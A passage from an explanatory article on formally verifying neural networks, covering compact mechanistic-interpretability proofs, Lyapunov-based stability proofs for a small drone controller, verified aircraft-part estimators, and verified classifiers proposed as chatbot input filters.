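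This assurance does not hold against an attacker, who searches for bad inputs instead of drawing them at random. Random samples would almost certainly miss counterexamples as well hidden as those in SoundnessBench. Even without attackers, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would allow 1,000 failures a day in a service that answers a million requests a day. Measuring that rate also requires someone to define what counts as a failure.

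### Proofs based on how a model works

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to turn an explanation of a model into a proof of the model's accuracy. They trained 151 transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to find the largest number in a short list. If the list has four numbers with 64 possible values each, there are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists, and the simplest proof runs the model on all of them.

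A shorter proof uses the attention head's mechanism, which is to pick out the largest number and copy it to the output. It only has to bound how far the weights depart from this pattern. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, while more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was small errors with no pattern that an explanation could capture. A proof has to use the worst case for each error, and these add up, much like the relaxation errors in bound propagation.

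Running a language model on every possible input is impossible, so any proof about all inputs would have to be compact, meaning that checking it takes less computation than running them all. A proof of accuracy also needs a correct answer for every input, which most requests to a chatbot don't have, unlike a task such as finding the largest number in a list.

### Where verifiers already fit: a stable controller

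Current verifiers are most useful for small components with precisely defined tasks, which are common in control engineering. In the LSNC-ReLU benchmark, for example, which has only 275 parameters, the property to prove is stability, meaning that a simulated drone that starts within a certain range of states returns to its target state.

The usual proof relies on a Lyapunov function V, which assigns each state a number that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If V falls at every step, the drone keeps getting closer to the target as V measures it. For a simple example, take a system whose state x grows by 20% per step unless a controller corrects it. The controller adds −0.7x, so the next state is 1.2x − 0.7x = 0.5x. With V(x) = |x|, the change in V is

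V(0.5x) − V(x) = 0.5|x| − |x| = −0.5|x|,

which is negative everywhere except at the target. The function |x| equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so even this V is a small ReLU network.

In LSNC-ReLU, a trained ReLU network also describes how the drone moves. A verifier can combine the networks into one that computes the change in V, then try to prove that this change is negative. The change is zero at the target, so Ladner and colleagues describe properties that each cover a ring of states around it, c₁ < V(x) < c₂. The states inside the smallest ring need a separate argument.

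A proof about a single step gives a guarantee for any length of time. If V decreases at every step that starts below c, then V never reaches c, and the drone cannot leave the region. The proof also covers whole regions of states, not just the areas around a few test points. Alpha-beta-CROWN can do this partly because the drone's state has only six numbers, few enough that it can split the regions into smaller parts and check each one.

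The weak point is again the world model, because the network that describes the drone's motion only approximates it. If the real next state differs from the predicted one by at most δ, and V changes by at most L times as much as the state, then a proved decrease in V of more than Lδ means that V also decreases for the real drone. But an engineer would have to establish δ for the real drone, including in wind and with worn parts.

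Ammann considers learned certificates of this kind promising for larger systems, such as a neural network that controls a power grid. Finding the function V can be hard, but training does that, and the verifier only has to check V.

### Aircraft parts and chatbot filters

The Collins Aerospace networks have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. Engineers can directly understand the properties being verified. One kind limits how much the estimate can change when 2 to 16 sensor readings are off by 5 to 40%. Another requires the estimate to move in the right direction when readings shift, and a third requires it to stay in an expected range for given ranges of readings. Collins Aerospace wants such proofs as evidence for the authorities that certify aircraft systems. The first two kinds apply only around selected test points, so proofs of them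 could support a safety case but not replace it. Daggitt lists further uses of Vehicle, including a drug-delivery system, a drone controller and a detector of network intrusions.

Small verified networks could also work alongside a frontier model. The safeNLP proposal suggests using verified classifiers to filter messages before they reach a larger system. One of safeNLP's two tasks comes from European legislation that requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when asked. A filter could recognise the question, and ordinary code could then print a fixed answer, which would be correct without any proof about the frontier model. The filter would still have to recognise every way of asking, which the safeNLP proofs do not guarantee.
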